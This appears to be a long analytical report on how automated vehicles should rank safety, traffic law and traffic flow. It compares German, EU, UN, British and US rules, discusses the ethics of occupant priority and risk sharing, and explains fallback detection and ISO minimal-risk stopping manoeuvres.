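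These duties can conflict. A vehicle that stops in its lane before a flooded underpass causes no collision and breaks no rule, but it may block a main road for an hour. Reversing out might clear the road, but it carries some risk and may be illegal. The word "unreasonable" allows some disruption without specifying how much. A Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group told WP.29 in March 2026 that the texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, GlobalAutoRegs reports. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Under this approach, the manufacturer largely decides how to rank the duties in a hard case, and the authority judges whether its argument is sound.

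A guidance document on how to apply both texts was still a draft in the summer. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the drafters planned to restructure and refine it for a meeting in mid-September. Proposals for the guidance accept end states ranging from a stop in the lane to a parking space, a range the international standard ISO 23793-1 also addresses. These two end states may be equally safe on a quiet street but are very different on a motorway, so developers cannot determine which to aim for from a text alone if it accepts both as a mitigated risk condition.

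The reporting rules do not close this gap. Under SAE International's April 2026 proposal, manufacturers would have to report a failure to reach a minimal risk condition when the situation required one, but not a stop in an unsafe place or a conflict with other road users on the way to the stop. A fleet's vehicles could cut across cyclists on the way to the kerb, or stop just past the crest of a hill, and the manufacturer would have nothing to report under this heading. A resulting crash would presumably be reported under another heading, but near misses are more common than crashes and would give a regulator more information about how well a fallback works.

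### Great Britain: safely and legally

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if the vehicle can travel autonomously "safely and legally". Under the Act, a vehicle travels safely if it travels to an acceptably safe standard, and legally if it travels with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction.

Parliament cannot have meant legal compliance to take strict priority, since a vehicle with a low but positive risk of breaking a rule can still pass. The Act also does not let greater safety make up for poor legal compliance, or the reverse. A system that is twice as safe as a human driver still fails on legality if it constantly runs red lights, and one that never breaks a rule may fail on safety if it stops dead in fast traffic. The Act sets a minimum for each, but does not determine which manoeuvre the vehicle should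 choose once both are met.

The Statement of Safety Principles, which the Secretary of State must prepare and lay before Parliament, will supply some of the missing content. Under the Act, the principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that their use makes British roads safer overall. The Department for Transport opened a call for evidence on the principles in June 2025 and plans to have the full scheme operating in the second half of 2027. Until the principles are final, a developer cannot know how much weight they will give to the way a vehicle carries out a fallback, or whether they will cover how risk is distributed between passengers and others.

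The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, the advisory bodies whose work led to the Act, had asked much more concrete questions in their joint preliminary consultation paper *Automated Vehicles* (2018). They asked whether a system should be able to mount the pavement to avoid a collision, let an emergency vehicle pass or keep traffic flowing, and whether it would be acceptable to program a vehicle never to do so. Driving on the pavement is an offence, but many drivers put two wheels on the kerb to let an ambulance pass, and few people would want them prosecuted. Vehicles designed to do the same would do it every time the programmed conditions were met, on thousands of streets, even where their sensors had missed a child in a doorway.

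The Commissions also asked whether an ADS should ever exceed the speed limit within the tolerances that the police currently accept. Slightly exceeding the limit may be safer for a car that is halfway through overtaking when a lorry appears. But police apply these tolerances after the event, partly because speedometers and detectors are imprecise, and an engineer who wrote them into software would turn them into the real limit. The 2024 Act does not settle either question. It makes a company responsible for how the vehicle drives, and regulators can respond to infractions with compliance notices, fines or suspension of the authorisation. Whether a vehicle may mount the pavement is therefore part of a judgement about how many and what kinds of infractions are acceptable.

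### The United States

American federal law does not rank the three objectives. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and no agency approves a vehicle type before sale. The standards cover equipment and performance, such as brakes, lights and crash protection, but none specifies when an ADS must end a trip, where it must stop, or whether it may cross a solid line to avoid a crash.

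Federal law imposes duties once vehicles are on the road. A manufacturer must recall vehicles with a defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can treat dangerous driving software as such a defect. Since 2021, companies that make or operate ADS-equipped vehicles have also had to report certain crashes to NHTSA. This reporting duty does not cover a robotaxi that stops in a bad place without being involved in a crash. The UN texts have a similar gap.

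US states set traffic law, and some, such as California in its 2026 rules, have written specific duties for driverless vehicles. A manufacturer therefore answers to a federal agency for unreasonable risk and to the states for breaches of traffic rules. No federal statute specifies which authority the manufacturer must satisfy when a manoeuvre is safer but unlawful.

### Breaking a rule to avert harm

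Almost every duty to obey traffic law is less rigid than it looks, because the law allows many exceptions. Some are written into the rules themselves. The British rules on road markings allow a driver to cross a solid white line to avoid an accident, or to pass a stationary vehicle if it is safe. In the scaffolding case, a car in Britain could therefore cross the line to avoid the poles without breaking the rule. Many American states let a driver go left of the centre line to get round an obstruction, provided the driver yields to oncoming traffic.

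Where the rule has no exception, a driver may have a general defence. German law has one for minor offences, in section 16 of the Regulatory Offences Act, and a nearly identical one in section 34 of the Criminal Code. The driver must face a present danger to life, limb, property or another legal interest and have no other way to avert it. The interest protected must substantially outweigh the one harmed, and the act must be an appropriate means of averting the danger. If these conditions hold, the act is lawful. Crossing a solid line into an empty lane to save a life plainly qualifies, but killing one person to save another does not, because neither life outweighs the other. The American Model Penal Code, which many states have drawn on, has a similar "choice of evils" defence in section 3.02.

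English law relies more on an excuse called duress of circumstances. In *R v Willer* (1986), a driver drove over a pavement into a shopping precinct to escape a gang of youths, and the Court of Appeal quashed his conviction for reckless driving. In *R v Martin* (1989), the court set out the test. The defendant must have acted out of a reasonable fear of death or serious injury, and a sober person of reasonable firmness might have done the same.

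It is much less certain that any of this helps a manufacturer, who writes the vehicle's response months before the danger arises. The written exceptions cause the least difficulty. They apply in set circumstances whoever or whatever is driving, so a vehicle that crosses a line in those circumstances is obeying the law. An engineer can program them like any other rule, although a word such as "necessary" is hard to turn into code.

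The German type of defence might extend to the manufacturer, but this is contestable. One objection is that no danger is present when the engineer writes the code. A reasonable reply is that the code has no effect until the danger arises, and a conditional instruction should be lawful if every act it produces is lawful. That condition is hard to meet. A court normally examines one driver's choice on one set of facts, but the manufacturer has to define a class of situations in advance, and some of them will turn out badly. For example, the sensors may fail to detect a motorcycle in a lane that appears empty. The Model Penal Code also withdraws the defence from a person who recklessly or negligently brought about the situation, if the charge requires only recklessness or negligence. A prosecutor could argue that this exception applies to a manufacturer whose planner drives too fast in fog.

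Excuses based on human fear do not fit software, so they do not support programming a vehicle to put its occupants first. The English test considers what the defendant feared and how a person of ordinary courage would have reacted, but an engineer writing code has no relevant fear. Section 35 of the German Criminal Code contains a comparable excuse for people who commit an unlawful act to save themselves, a relative or someone close to them. A father who steers into a stranger to save his children may escape punishment under it. His act is still unlawful, but it can be excused because few people could have done otherwise. A company has no such tie to its passengers and is under no such pressure when it writes the code.

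Prosecution for a traffic offence worries a manufacturer less than losing its approval or being sued after a crash. It therefore matters whether a vehicle that departs from a rule in an emergency still "complies" with traffic law for the purposes of approval. Under the British Act, an infraction depends broadly on whether a human driver would have committed an offence in the vehicle's place. On that definition, a manoeuvre that a driver could defend is arguably no infraction, but the point is untested, and it is unclear how a defence based on fear would apply to an imagined driver. The German committee's "equivalent effect" suggests a similar reading, since a driver who acts under section 16 also acts lawfully. When there is time, Germany avoids the problem by making the vehicle stop and leaving the decision to a person, but in an emergency that lasts two seconds, manufacturers have to rely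 on interpretation of the law.

### Which priority comes first

None of these texts puts the occupants first, and only the EU regulation expressly forbids ranking their lives above those of other people.

| Text | Status in late 2026 | What comes first |
|---|---|---|
| German Road Traffic Act, sections 1d to 1l | In force since July 2021 | For continuing a trip, traffic law, unless the supervisor approves a safe way past the rule. For unavoidable harm, human life. For the stop itself, the safety of everyone, unranked. |
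| Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 | In force; consolidated version of March 2026 | Human life, with lives inside the vehicle not ranked above lives outside. Traffic rules also bind, with no stated order between the two. |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Adopted 24 June 2026; not yet in force | No clear ranking among avoiding collisions, obeying traffic rules and keeping traffic moving. The manufacturer argues its choice in a safety case. |
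| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Adopted 24 June 2026; takes effect only through national law | As in UN Regulation No. 185. |
| Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Great Britain) | Enacted; full operation planned for the second half of 2027 | Safety and legality as two separate minimums, neither above the other. |
| US federal vehicle safety law | In force | Freedom from unreasonable safety risk. Traffic rules are a matter for the states. |

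## Ethical arguments for putting occupants, total risk or the law first

There is still a serious moral case for putting occupants first, and the laws leave manufacturers enough discretion that they need reasons for the ranking they program.

### Protecting the people inside

One argument for occupant priority is that people who board a bus or taxi give up control over their own safety, and in return the carrier takes on a duty to them that it does not owe to strangers. California's Civil Code, for example, requires anyone who carries people for payment to use "the utmost care and diligence" for their safety, while an ordinary driver owes other road users only reasonable care. A robotaxi company looks like a carrier, but the manufacturer of a privately owned car does not.

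The duty determines how hard the company must try to protect its passengers, but it does not permit the company to move a danger onto somebody else, just as it would not excuse a bus driver who drove onto the pavement into a queue of people. The duty still matters in most fallbacks, because a company can often do more for its passengers without endangering anyone else. For instance, the vehicle could drive another 200 metres to a lay-by instead of leaving them in a live lane.

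A second argument is that the vehicle has better information about the people inside it than about anyone else. Christoph von Hugo, the Mercedes-Benz manager in charge of driver assistance and active safety, made this argument in an interview at the Paris motor show in October 2016, and the company disowned it about two weeks later. *Save the driver, says Benz* (Taylor, 2016) quotes him as saying that if you know you can save one person, you should "save the one in the car". He reasoned that crashes are complicated, so if the car sacrifices its occupants to spare others, those others may be hurt anyway in whatever happens next. He added that 99 per cent of the engineering work went into keeping cars out of such situations.

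*Car and Driver* ran the remarks and other outlets picked them up. Morris (2016), in *Mercedes-Benz’s Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger Lives Over Bystanders*, thought the policy would attract buyers but found the point about certainty more widely persuasive. On 20 October *Fortune* added an update to that article, in which Mercedes insisted that von Hugo had been misquoted. Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians* printed a longer statement from Daimler, then the parent company. Daimler denied that programmers or automated systems had the right to weigh human lives, and said it had never decided in favour of occupants. It also claimed that German law forbade deciding for one person and against another. Mercedes told Jalopnik that the quotation left out some of von Hugo's words, but the statement did not include them, so readers could not judge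 how much the omission had changed his meaning.

Daimler's account of the law was stricter than the Act that Germany's parliament passed in 2021, which does not clearly forbid favouring passengers. A 2022 ordinance added a clear ban, which some lawyers call the "Mercedes rule". It is much like the EU's ban on ranking the lives of people outside the vehicle below those of people inside it.

Von Hugo's argument is about probabilities, so it supports occupant priority only when the probabilities favour the occupants. Often they don't, because occupants have seat belts, airbags and a crumple zone, and a pedestrian has none of these. If the vehicle must hit either a barrier or a pedestrian at 50 km/h, its better information about the occupants mostly shows that they will probably survive.

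The argument for putting occupants first to keep buyers' trust is harder to dismiss. Surveys have found that many people approve of cars that would sacrifice their occupants but would not buy one. If automated cars crash less than human drivers do, a rule that puts buyers off could delay their adoption and lead to more deaths than it prevents in rare emergencies. This assumes that the cars are safer and that customers know and care how the software ranks their safety. The second assumption seems doubtful for people hailing a robotaxi.

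The main objection to all three arguments is that occupant priority shifts risk onto people who never agreed to it. The Prindle Institute, an American ethics institute, published a commentary objecting that buyers of such cars could put their own safety above everyone else's "by writing a check". Defenders can reply that nobody is obliged to die for a stranger. The German Ethics Commission, which included a member of Daimler's management board, took this view in *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), the report from which the 2021 Act drew its principles. The commission considered a car on a hillside road that detects children playing ahead and could avoid them only by driving over the cliff. It concluded that protecting oneself does not automatically rank below protecting innocent people, because a duty to sacrifice one's own life would be incompatible with human dignity.

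That reply justifies only limited priority for occupants. It allows a manufacturer not to program the car to drive off the cliff, but it doesn't justify steering at a cyclist who would otherwise have been safe. The commission made a similar distinction when it added that people involved in creating the risks of mobility must not sacrifice those who are not.

### Counting everyone's risk equally

Risk minimisation rests on the idea that an injury matters equally whoever suffers it. Most people are passengers on some days and pedestrians on others. If they had to choose a rule without knowing which they would be when something went wrong, they would have good reason to choose the one that causes the least total harm. The Ethics Commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who those few will be.

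The comparison works only if the risks are spread fairly evenly, and a vehicle that minimises the total may put them on the same people every time. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) repeats an example from the philosopher Patrick Lin. A car that must hit one of two cyclists minimises expected harm by hitting the one wearing a helmet, who is more likely to survive. This would penalise cyclists for taking care. Risk can also fall repeatedly on the same people in ordinary driving, because software makes the same choice on every trip, while human drivers are inconsistent. For example, a fleet that keeps slightly further from lorries may pass every cyclist slightly closer, leaving cyclists to bear the remaining risk even if the total falls.

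The other difficulty is that the vehicle does not have the numbers needed to calculate $R(a)$. D'Amato and colleagues point out that no system can accurately predict the outcome of a collision several seconds ahead, and the Ethics Commission conceded much the same about the technology of 2017. A defender of risk minimisation can reply that rough rankings are often enough. Hitting something at 20 km/h is better than hitting it at 50, and hitting a parked van is better than hitting a person. That is a fair answer for familiar objects, but in an unanticipated situation the system may have misidentified the object, and then even the rough ranking can be wrong.

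### Limits on what one person may bear

Several proposals keep the concern for total harm but restrict how much of it can fall on one person. Write $r_i(a)=p_i(a)s_i(a)$ for the expected harm to person $i$. The simplest restriction is a cap, which rules out any manoeuvre that gives someone more than a fixed amount $c$. An equal-distribution rule adds a penalty for unequal shares, so that the vehicle minimises

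$$R(a)+\lambda D(a)$$

where $D(a)$ is the gap between the largest and smallest individual share, and $\lambda$ sets how much the gap matters. A maximin rule makes the worst-off person as well off as possible, which here means choosing the manoeuvre with the smallest $\max_i r_i(a)$. The philosopher Derek Leben proposed a rule of this kind for automated vehicles in 2017, drawing on John Rawls's theory of justice.

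Suppose one manoeuvre gives a cyclist an expected harm of 6, in arbitrary units, and two passengers none, while another gives each of the three people 3. The totals are 6 and 9, so a vehicle that simply minimises total risk chooses the first. Under maximin it chooses the second, because the largest harm to any one person is 3 rather than 6. Under equal distribution it also chooses the second once $\lambda$ is above 0.5, and a cap of 5 on each person's expected harm rules out the first.

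Each restriction has a drawback. Under maximin, the number of people who share the burden doesn't matter, so the vehicle would raise forty bus passengers from 0 to 5 to bring the cyclist down from 6 to 5. If $\lambda$ is large enough, the equal-distribution rule ranks harming everyone equally above harming one person less and the rest not at all. A cap gives no guidance when every manoeuvre exceeds it, which is most likely in the worst emergencies. Combining a cap with risk minimisation among the remaining manoeuvres seems the most workable of these options, since it rules out the extreme cases and otherwise keeps the total low, but someone has to justify the level of the cap.

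People who ask for a fair distribution of risk may also mean different things by it. The Ethics Commission thought that programming to minimise the number of victims could be justified if it reduced the risk to every road user "in equal measure". The European Commission's expert group recommends in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020) that vehicles may have to behave differently around pedestrians and cyclists to give them the same level of protection as other road users. If cyclists start with five times the risk of car passengers, halving everyone's risk meets the Ethics Commission's condition but leaves cyclists at five times the passengers' risk. Under the expert group's recommendation, the vehicle would have to give cyclists more room or slow down further, and its passengers would lose some time.

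### Obeying the law

The moral case for putting the law first begins with predictability. Pedestrians can step out on a green signal because drivers are supposed to stop at red, and they lose that assurance if vehicles obey the signal only selectively. Rules also help when information is poor. A vehicle may be unable to identify an object in the road but still clearly detect that the centre line is solid.

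D'Amato and colleagues also argue from democratic authority. If automated vehicles strictly follow the traffic code, a legislature can change how they drive by changing the code. This gives it more control than it has over human drivers, who may ignore the change. A developer who thinks a rule does nothing for safety should raise it openly with regulators rather than decide privately which laws its fleet will follow. Legal priority also simplifies liability. After a crash, the injured person can point to a published rule the vehicle broke, and the company must explain why it broke it. Under risk minimisation, the two sides would have to argue over the company's own estimates of harm.

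One objection to putting the law first is that traffic law was written for people, who use judgement to fill its gaps. According to Mercedes-Benz's *Responsibility for technological progress*, the company could not simply load Germany's traffic regulations into its systems. Lawyers, developers and safety staff spent months working out a technical equivalent for every regulation. American codes require a "reasonable and prudent" following distance, which an engineer has to specify in metres.

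Strict obedience to traffic law can also raise the risk. Chris Gerdes, an engineering professor at Stanford, showed this with a test car on a closed street, where sawhorses and cones stood in for a road crew working over a manhole. The car could either cross a double yellow line or endanger the crew. Carrier Management (2015) reports that it veered at the last moment and nearly hit the cones. A partial manoeuvre like this is a danger whenever software weighs a traffic rule against other goals, because a small breach may still break the law without preventing a crash.

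Obeying the law can conflict with safety even when a vehicle is stopping. D'Amato and colleagues report a Florida court ruling that stopping more than 12 inches from the kerb gave the police sufficient grounds to stop a driver. If a vehicle with failing steering stopped 20 inches from the kerb, and another attempt to get closer would endanger someone, few people would want it to try again.

### Exceptional driving

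Gerdes and five co-authors, working with Ford, tried to answer these objections using the law itself. Ford has a corporate policy of always following the law, and Gerdes told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that the project began with the question of whether this applied to automated driving. They concluded that it does, provided "the law" includes court decisions and jury instructions as well as the traffic code. They found that this wider body of law centres on a duty of care, which requires drivers to act reasonably, keep a lookout and control their vehicles. Under California's jury instructions, this can include swerving if that is a reasonable way to avoid a collision.

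D'Amato and colleagues turn this into ordered principles. The vehicle must maintain its duty of care to each road user, and it may not breach its duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another. Within that limit, it may break a traffic rule if a collision is imminent, no lawful manoeuvre would avoid it, and following the rule would lead to greater harm. Otherwise it obeys explicit rules. Some rules call for judgement, such as one that allows drivers to cross into the opposing lane to get round an obstruction. In these cases the vehicle may choose the interpretation that keeps traffic moving if this creates no unreasonable risk.

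To make the principles programmable, the paper defines three nested zones around the vehicle. The outermost marks where other road users might force an uncomfortable manoeuvre. The middle one, the duty-of-care zone, marks the minimum acceptable distance to another road user. It grows with speed and also depends on factors such as road surface and whether the other party is a pedestrian. The innermost, the collision zone, is the vehicle plus a margin for sensor error. If someone enters the duty-of-care zone, the vehicle must try to restore the distance while obeying the traffic code. It may consider breaking the code only if it predicts that they will reach the collision zone. Even then, it must predict that it will be back within the law, or in a minimal risk condition, by the end of the manoeuvre.

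In the paper's worked example, a pedestrian steps into the path of a vehicle on a road with a double yellow line, and braking alone would not prevent a collision. If the oncoming lane is empty, the vehicle crosses the line. If another car is coming and the swerve would bring it inside the duty-of-care zone, the vehicle stays in its lane and brakes as hard as it can, even though it may hit the pedestrian. In the scaffolding case, the vehicle could cross the solid line because the oncoming lane is empty, but it could not move onto the shoulder because the cyclist is there. If a bend hid the oncoming lane, crossing would be much harder to justify. D'Amato and colleagues note that a driver who moves into an area they cannot see may be negligent, because they cannot reasonably determine the harm they might cause.

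The great advantage of this proposal, and also its main weakness, is that the vehicle does not have to compare one person's injuries with another's. The paper counts any collision as harm, whatever its severity, so a vehicle would hit the pedestrian at speed even if the alternative were to scrape the door of an oncoming car. The authors accept that the principles do not guarantee the best outcome. They reply that people are entitled not to be drawn into somebody else's emergency, and cite the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's view that rights come before total benefit. This reply is convincing if the person drawn in risks serious injury, but much less so if they risk only a dented door.

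Much also depends on where a developer draws the duty-of-care zone. If it is too wide, the vehicle gives up swerves that would have saved someone, while too narrow a zone makes the duty mean little. The model in Gerdes's later talk, *How Duty of Care Defines Society’s Top-Level Safety Requirement for Automated Vehicles*, still leaves developers some freedom in drawing the zone.

Under the proposal, if a failure leaves the vehicle unable to sense its surroundings during an emergency, it must keep following the requirements that applied just before the failure, on the assumption that the hazard is still there. When no collision is imminent, the vehicle must obey explicit rules even if it is stuck and has to wait. D'Amato and colleagues concede that this will reduce mobility somewhat compared with human driving.

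### What the two expert groups concluded

The German Ethics Commission focused mainly on avoiding dilemmas through defensive driving, better sensors and brakes, and limits on where vehicles may operate. It also put people before property, as the Act later did. The members knew this rule could cause harm, since damage to a road tanker could cause an oil spill and damage to the power grid could black out a metropolitan region. They adopted it anyway because engineers could build it and it would work in most cases.

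They were less settled about choices between lives. Their rules prohibit weighing personal characteristics or offsetting victims against one another, though general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". They disagreed about whether a car may turn towards one person to spare several who are already in danger, and asked for more research. They were clear that in an emergency the vehicle must reach a "safe condition" without human help, and wanted a harmonised definition of that condition.

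Parliament adopted only part of this. Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, point out that the Act does not define personal characteristics, so it is unclear whether a vehicle could treat a jaywalker differently from someone crossing lawfully. They think the Act probably follows the commission's reluctance to offset some lives against a greater number, but they want the public sector to say so plainly and not leave the question to companies.

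The European Commission's group of 14 experts regarded traffic rules as a means to safety. It asked policymakers to consider when a rule should change, when a vehicle might be allowed to break it, and when the vehicle should hand the decision to a human. Three of the group's members and two colleagues took this further in *Ethics of automated vehicles* (Reed, Leiman and colleagues, 2021), which examines speeding and mounting the pavement as cases where breaking a rule might reduce risk. The group declined to prescribe exact behaviour in unavoidable crashes. It proposed that a vehicle's conduct can count as ethical if it results from the way the vehicle distributes risk all the time, with the aim of improving safety and equality between types of road user. The group preferred this focus on everyday risk even though its chairman, Jean-François Bonnefon, had co-written the best-known surveys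 built on crash dilemmas.

### Why trolley problems fit badly

Philosophers devised the trolley problem to explain why apparently similar cases call for different moral answers, not to program vehicles. In Philippa Foot's 1967 version, the driver of a runaway tram must choose between a track with five workers and a track with one. Thomson later gave the choice to a bystander at a switch. Both took the right answer in each case more or less for granted. German criminal lawyers had used comparable cases earlier, Josef Kohler in 1915 and Hans Welzel in 1951, to ask whether a court should punish someone who had already acted. A regulator of automated vehicles, by contrast, has to decide in advance, for many vehicles and people it cannot identify.

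The more important difference between trolley cases and driving is how much information is available. In a trolley case, the person choosing knows that there are only two options and who will die under each. An automated vehicle has only estimates of whether it will hit someone, and less reliable estimates of how badly they will be hurt. It is comparing chances of avoiding harm, which is morally different from deliberately killing one person to save five. In an unanticipated situation it has even less to go on, because it may not have considered the best manoeuvre and may misidentify objects around it. One image-recognition system classified an apple as an iPod because somebody had stuck a label on it. A rule for choosing between one pedestrian and five is of little use if the vehicle cannot tell whether any pedestrians are present.

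Some legal scholars accept most of this and still defend the dilemmas. They argue that with millions of vehicles on the road, even very rare events will happen somewhere, and if the law doesn't specify how the software should respond, a company will decide. Letting the car continue straight ahead or choose at random is also a decision. On one version of this argument, the state's duty to protect life under Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights favours programming that protects the larger group, although the Convention neither clearly requires nor clearly forbids such programming.

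Dilemmas in which a vehicle must choose between two fatal crashes show what a ranking of priorities implies when everything else is equal. A company that claims to minimise risk should be able to say whether it would give a passenger and a pedestrian equal weight. But these dilemmas are a poor guide to which situations matter most. The distance a vehicle keeps from cyclists affects far more people than such a choice, and so does whether it stops when it cannot interpret what is ahead.

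### Choosing without probabilities

All three priorities need a rule for choosing an action when the probabilities are unknown. Suppose smoke from a burning field drifts across a motorway, which the designers never considered. The vehicle cannot detect whether the road beyond is clear or has a stationary queue on it. These harm scores are invented, and only their proportions matter.

| Manoeuvre | Road clear | Queue in the smoke |
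|---|---|---|
| Drive on at speed | 0 | 100 |
| Stop in the lane before the smoke | 2 | 10 |
| Slow down and look, then stop if there is a queue | 0.5 | 10.5 |

Let $q$ be the probability of a queue. Driving on has an expected harm of $100q$, and stopping has $2(1-q)+10q=2+8q$. Between those two options, expected value favours stopping when $q$ is above about 2.2 per cent. The threshold is low because a crash would be much worse than the inconvenience and danger of a needless stop. But if $q$ is known only to lie between 0.1 and 10 per cent, the calculation does not show which option is better. Assuming even odds whenever the probability is unknown would favour stopping, but the vehicle would then also stop for every drifting plastic bag.

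Maximin does not require $q$. Under uncertainty, it compares manoeuvres by their worst possible outcomes, whereas the rule for sharing risk compares them by how the worst-off person fares. The worst scores here are 100, 10 and 10.5, so the vehicle stops. Maximin favours stopping whenever the worst consequence of a stop is milder than the worst consequence of going on, as it usually is on a quiet street but may not be on a motorway. If a lorry might be following with an inattentive driver, and being hit by it scores 120, maximin rules out stopping however unlikely the lorry is. The choice then depends on which disasters the engineers thought to include, which is awkward for a rule meant to deal with what they did not foresee.

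The third approach is to keep options open by slowing down until the vehicle can stop within the distance it can see. At $q=5$ per cent, this has an expected harm of 1.0, against 2.4 for stopping at once and 5 for driving on. It remains the best of the three for any $q$ between about 0.6 and 75 per cent, so choosing it does not require a precise estimate of $q$. This result assumes that slowing down will reveal what is in the smoke. If the sensors cannot detect what is in the smoke at any speed, slowing down adds risk without providing any information.

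Keeping options open favours a complete stop when the vehicle can easily undo it, for instance in a side street where it can wait for remote assistance and then drive on. It counts against stopping on a level crossing, where a train may arrive before anyone responds. It helps very little in the scaffolding case, because the vehicle has about two seconds to act and waiting would leave it no room to swerve.

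## How a vehicle detects an unforeseen situation and chooses where to stop

A vehicle can keep its options open only if it detects that something is odd while it still has options. In a fallback, the vehicle first detects the problem, then chooses a manoeuvre and stops. Somebody later has to decide whether it can move again. Engineers and regulators have written detailed rules for the manoeuvre, but far fewer for detecting the problem or for moving again after a stop.

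### Detecting that something is wrong

Vehicle faults are the easiest problems to detect. Components report their condition many times a second, and a supervising computer treats a missing or implausible report as a failure. The computer can also compare sensors that should agree. If the radar detects a stationary object 40 metres ahead and the lidar detects nothing there, one of them is probably wrong, even though neither has reported a fault.

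To monitor the ODD, the vehicle compares current conditions with the developer's list. Position, speed and time of day are simple to check, but rain and fog are harder because they come in degrees. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an ODD that requires humidity below 90 per cent. If humidity hovers around that value, the vehicle could leave and re-enter its ODD many times without detecting it. Engineers can reduce the switching by setting a stricter limit for re-entry than for exit, but the vehicle still has to measure the condition correctly.

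An event that nobody anticipated is on neither the list of faults nor the list of ODD conditions. Out-of-distribution detection is meant to catch such events by flagging inputs that are unlike the data developers used to train the system. In one common version, a neural network turns each camera image into a list of numbers $z$, with similar scenes producing similar numbers. The developer records the average $\mu$ of these lists over the training images, and a matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how they vary. On the road, the vehicle computes how far the current scene lies from the average,

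$$d(z)=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}$$

and raises an alarm when $d(z)$ exceeds a threshold. With a low threshold the vehicle raises many false alarms, and with a high one it misses more real novelties.

Even a low error rate can cause frequent false alarms, because the vehicle checks constantly and real dangers are rare. At ten images a second, it checks 36,000 an hour, so an error rate of one in 10,000 would produce three or four false alarms every hour. Developers can reduce false alarms by requiring several suspicious images in a row, but this also delays the alarm when the danger is real.

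How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what the vehicle does after each one. In an invented example, a fleet meets one dangerous unforeseen situation per 100,000 km. Its detector catches 95 per cent of these situations and raises one false alarm per 1,000 km, so over 100,000 km it raises about 100 false alarms and, on average, 0.95 correct ones. If the vehicle stops in its lane after every alarm, and each stop has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a serious crash, the false alarms cause 0.1 crashes. The detector then prevents more crashes than it causes only if an undetected situation would end in a crash more than about 11 per cent of the time. If the vehicle slows down instead, with a one in 100,000 chance of causing a serious crash each time, the break-even point falls to about 0.1 per cent, provided that slowing down is enough to avert the crash. A lower-risk first response therefore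 lets developers use a much more sensitive detector.

Unusual scenes are often harmless, and dangerous ones can consist of familiar objects. A car covered in Christmas lights may look unlike anything in the training data, but it needs no special response. A lorry carrying traffic lights contains only objects the system can recognise, but the system may mistake the lights for real signals. A distance score may miss this danger because the image is fairly close to the training data and only the relation between the objects is unusual.

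This is one reason researchers have tried using language models, which can draw on general knowledge about what objects are for. However, a large model may take seconds to answer. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024), Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues split the task between a fast classifier and a slower language model. The classifier detects anomalies by comparing the current scene with normal experience. When it finds one, the language model chooses among several prepared fallbacks, while the planner moves the vehicle only in ways that keep all of them feasible. The classifier detected anomalies better than the GPT models of the time did by reasoning through each scene.

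*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to models that process images. While the robot is operating normally, the models identify places it could retreat to and failures that might occur. When a monitor raises an alarm, the system quickly plans a path to one of those places that avoids areas it has classed as unsafe. The system separated safe from unsafe situations more accurately than slow reasoning models prompted on the spot. The tests used synthetic scenes, data from a walking robot, simulations and a drone. They show that a model's output can reach a planner in time, but they are weak evidence about a car in traffic, because a drone can retreat to a rooftop and has no vehicle following it.

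If none of these methods raises an alarm, no fallback begins. Brettin and Salem's group describe an ADS that leaves its ODD without detecting it and keeps driving. It may manage well until something fails, and then nobody can be sure that it can stop safely, because its developers did not design it for those conditions. A fallback also does not begin when the system classifies a strange object as an ordinary one. The vehicle's ordinary collision avoidance still works, but it relies on the same misclassification. An objective that the developer built only into the fallback therefore gives no protection when the vehicle fails to recognise an unforeseen situation, which is a good reason to build it into normal driving too.

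### Ways of stopping

When the vehicle detects a problem, it has a few ways to stop. ISO 23793-1, *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), divides them into stops in a traffic lane and stops on the road shoulder.

The straight stop is the simplest. The vehicle brakes on a straight course without having to follow the lane, so it needs working brakes and enough stability not to veer. It may well stay in its lane on a straight road, but it will probably leave it on a bend. For an in-lane stop, the vehicle must also steer and know where the lane is. Painted lines are not essential, since ISO also accepts crash barriers, magnetic markers or the vehicle's position on a digital map as evidence of the lane boundary. A road-shoulder stop requires the most, because the vehicle must find a gap in each lane it crosses, check that the shoulder is clear, and keep enough power and steering to get there.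 ISO 23793-1 sets minimum requirements and tests for only the straight stop and the in-lane stop. A second part, still in draft, covers the road-shoulder stop.

ISO says the vehicle should choose the type of stop that best reduces risk to passengers and other road users, given the traffic and the vehicle's condition. The safest stop it can achieve is usually not the quickest, and it may switch to another type on the way. For instance, if its side sensors fail while it is heading for the shoulder, it can stop in its lane instead. It may also break traffic rules where this reduces the risk, and ISO gives stopping in a lane as an example.

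This ranking puts risk minimisation above legal priority. It also shows a problem with legal priority, since a vehicle that stops to avoid breaking one rule may break another by stopping. For example, a car might avoid crossing a solid line by halting on a road where stopping is prohibited.

Under ISO's rules, an ADS that has begun a minimal risk manoeuvre cannot return to normal driving by itself, so a false alarm that triggers one interrupts the trip until a person intervenes. But ISO does not count a temporary pause inside the ODD as a fallback, so the vehicle can slow down or wait in an unclear situation without starting a minimal risk manoeuvre.

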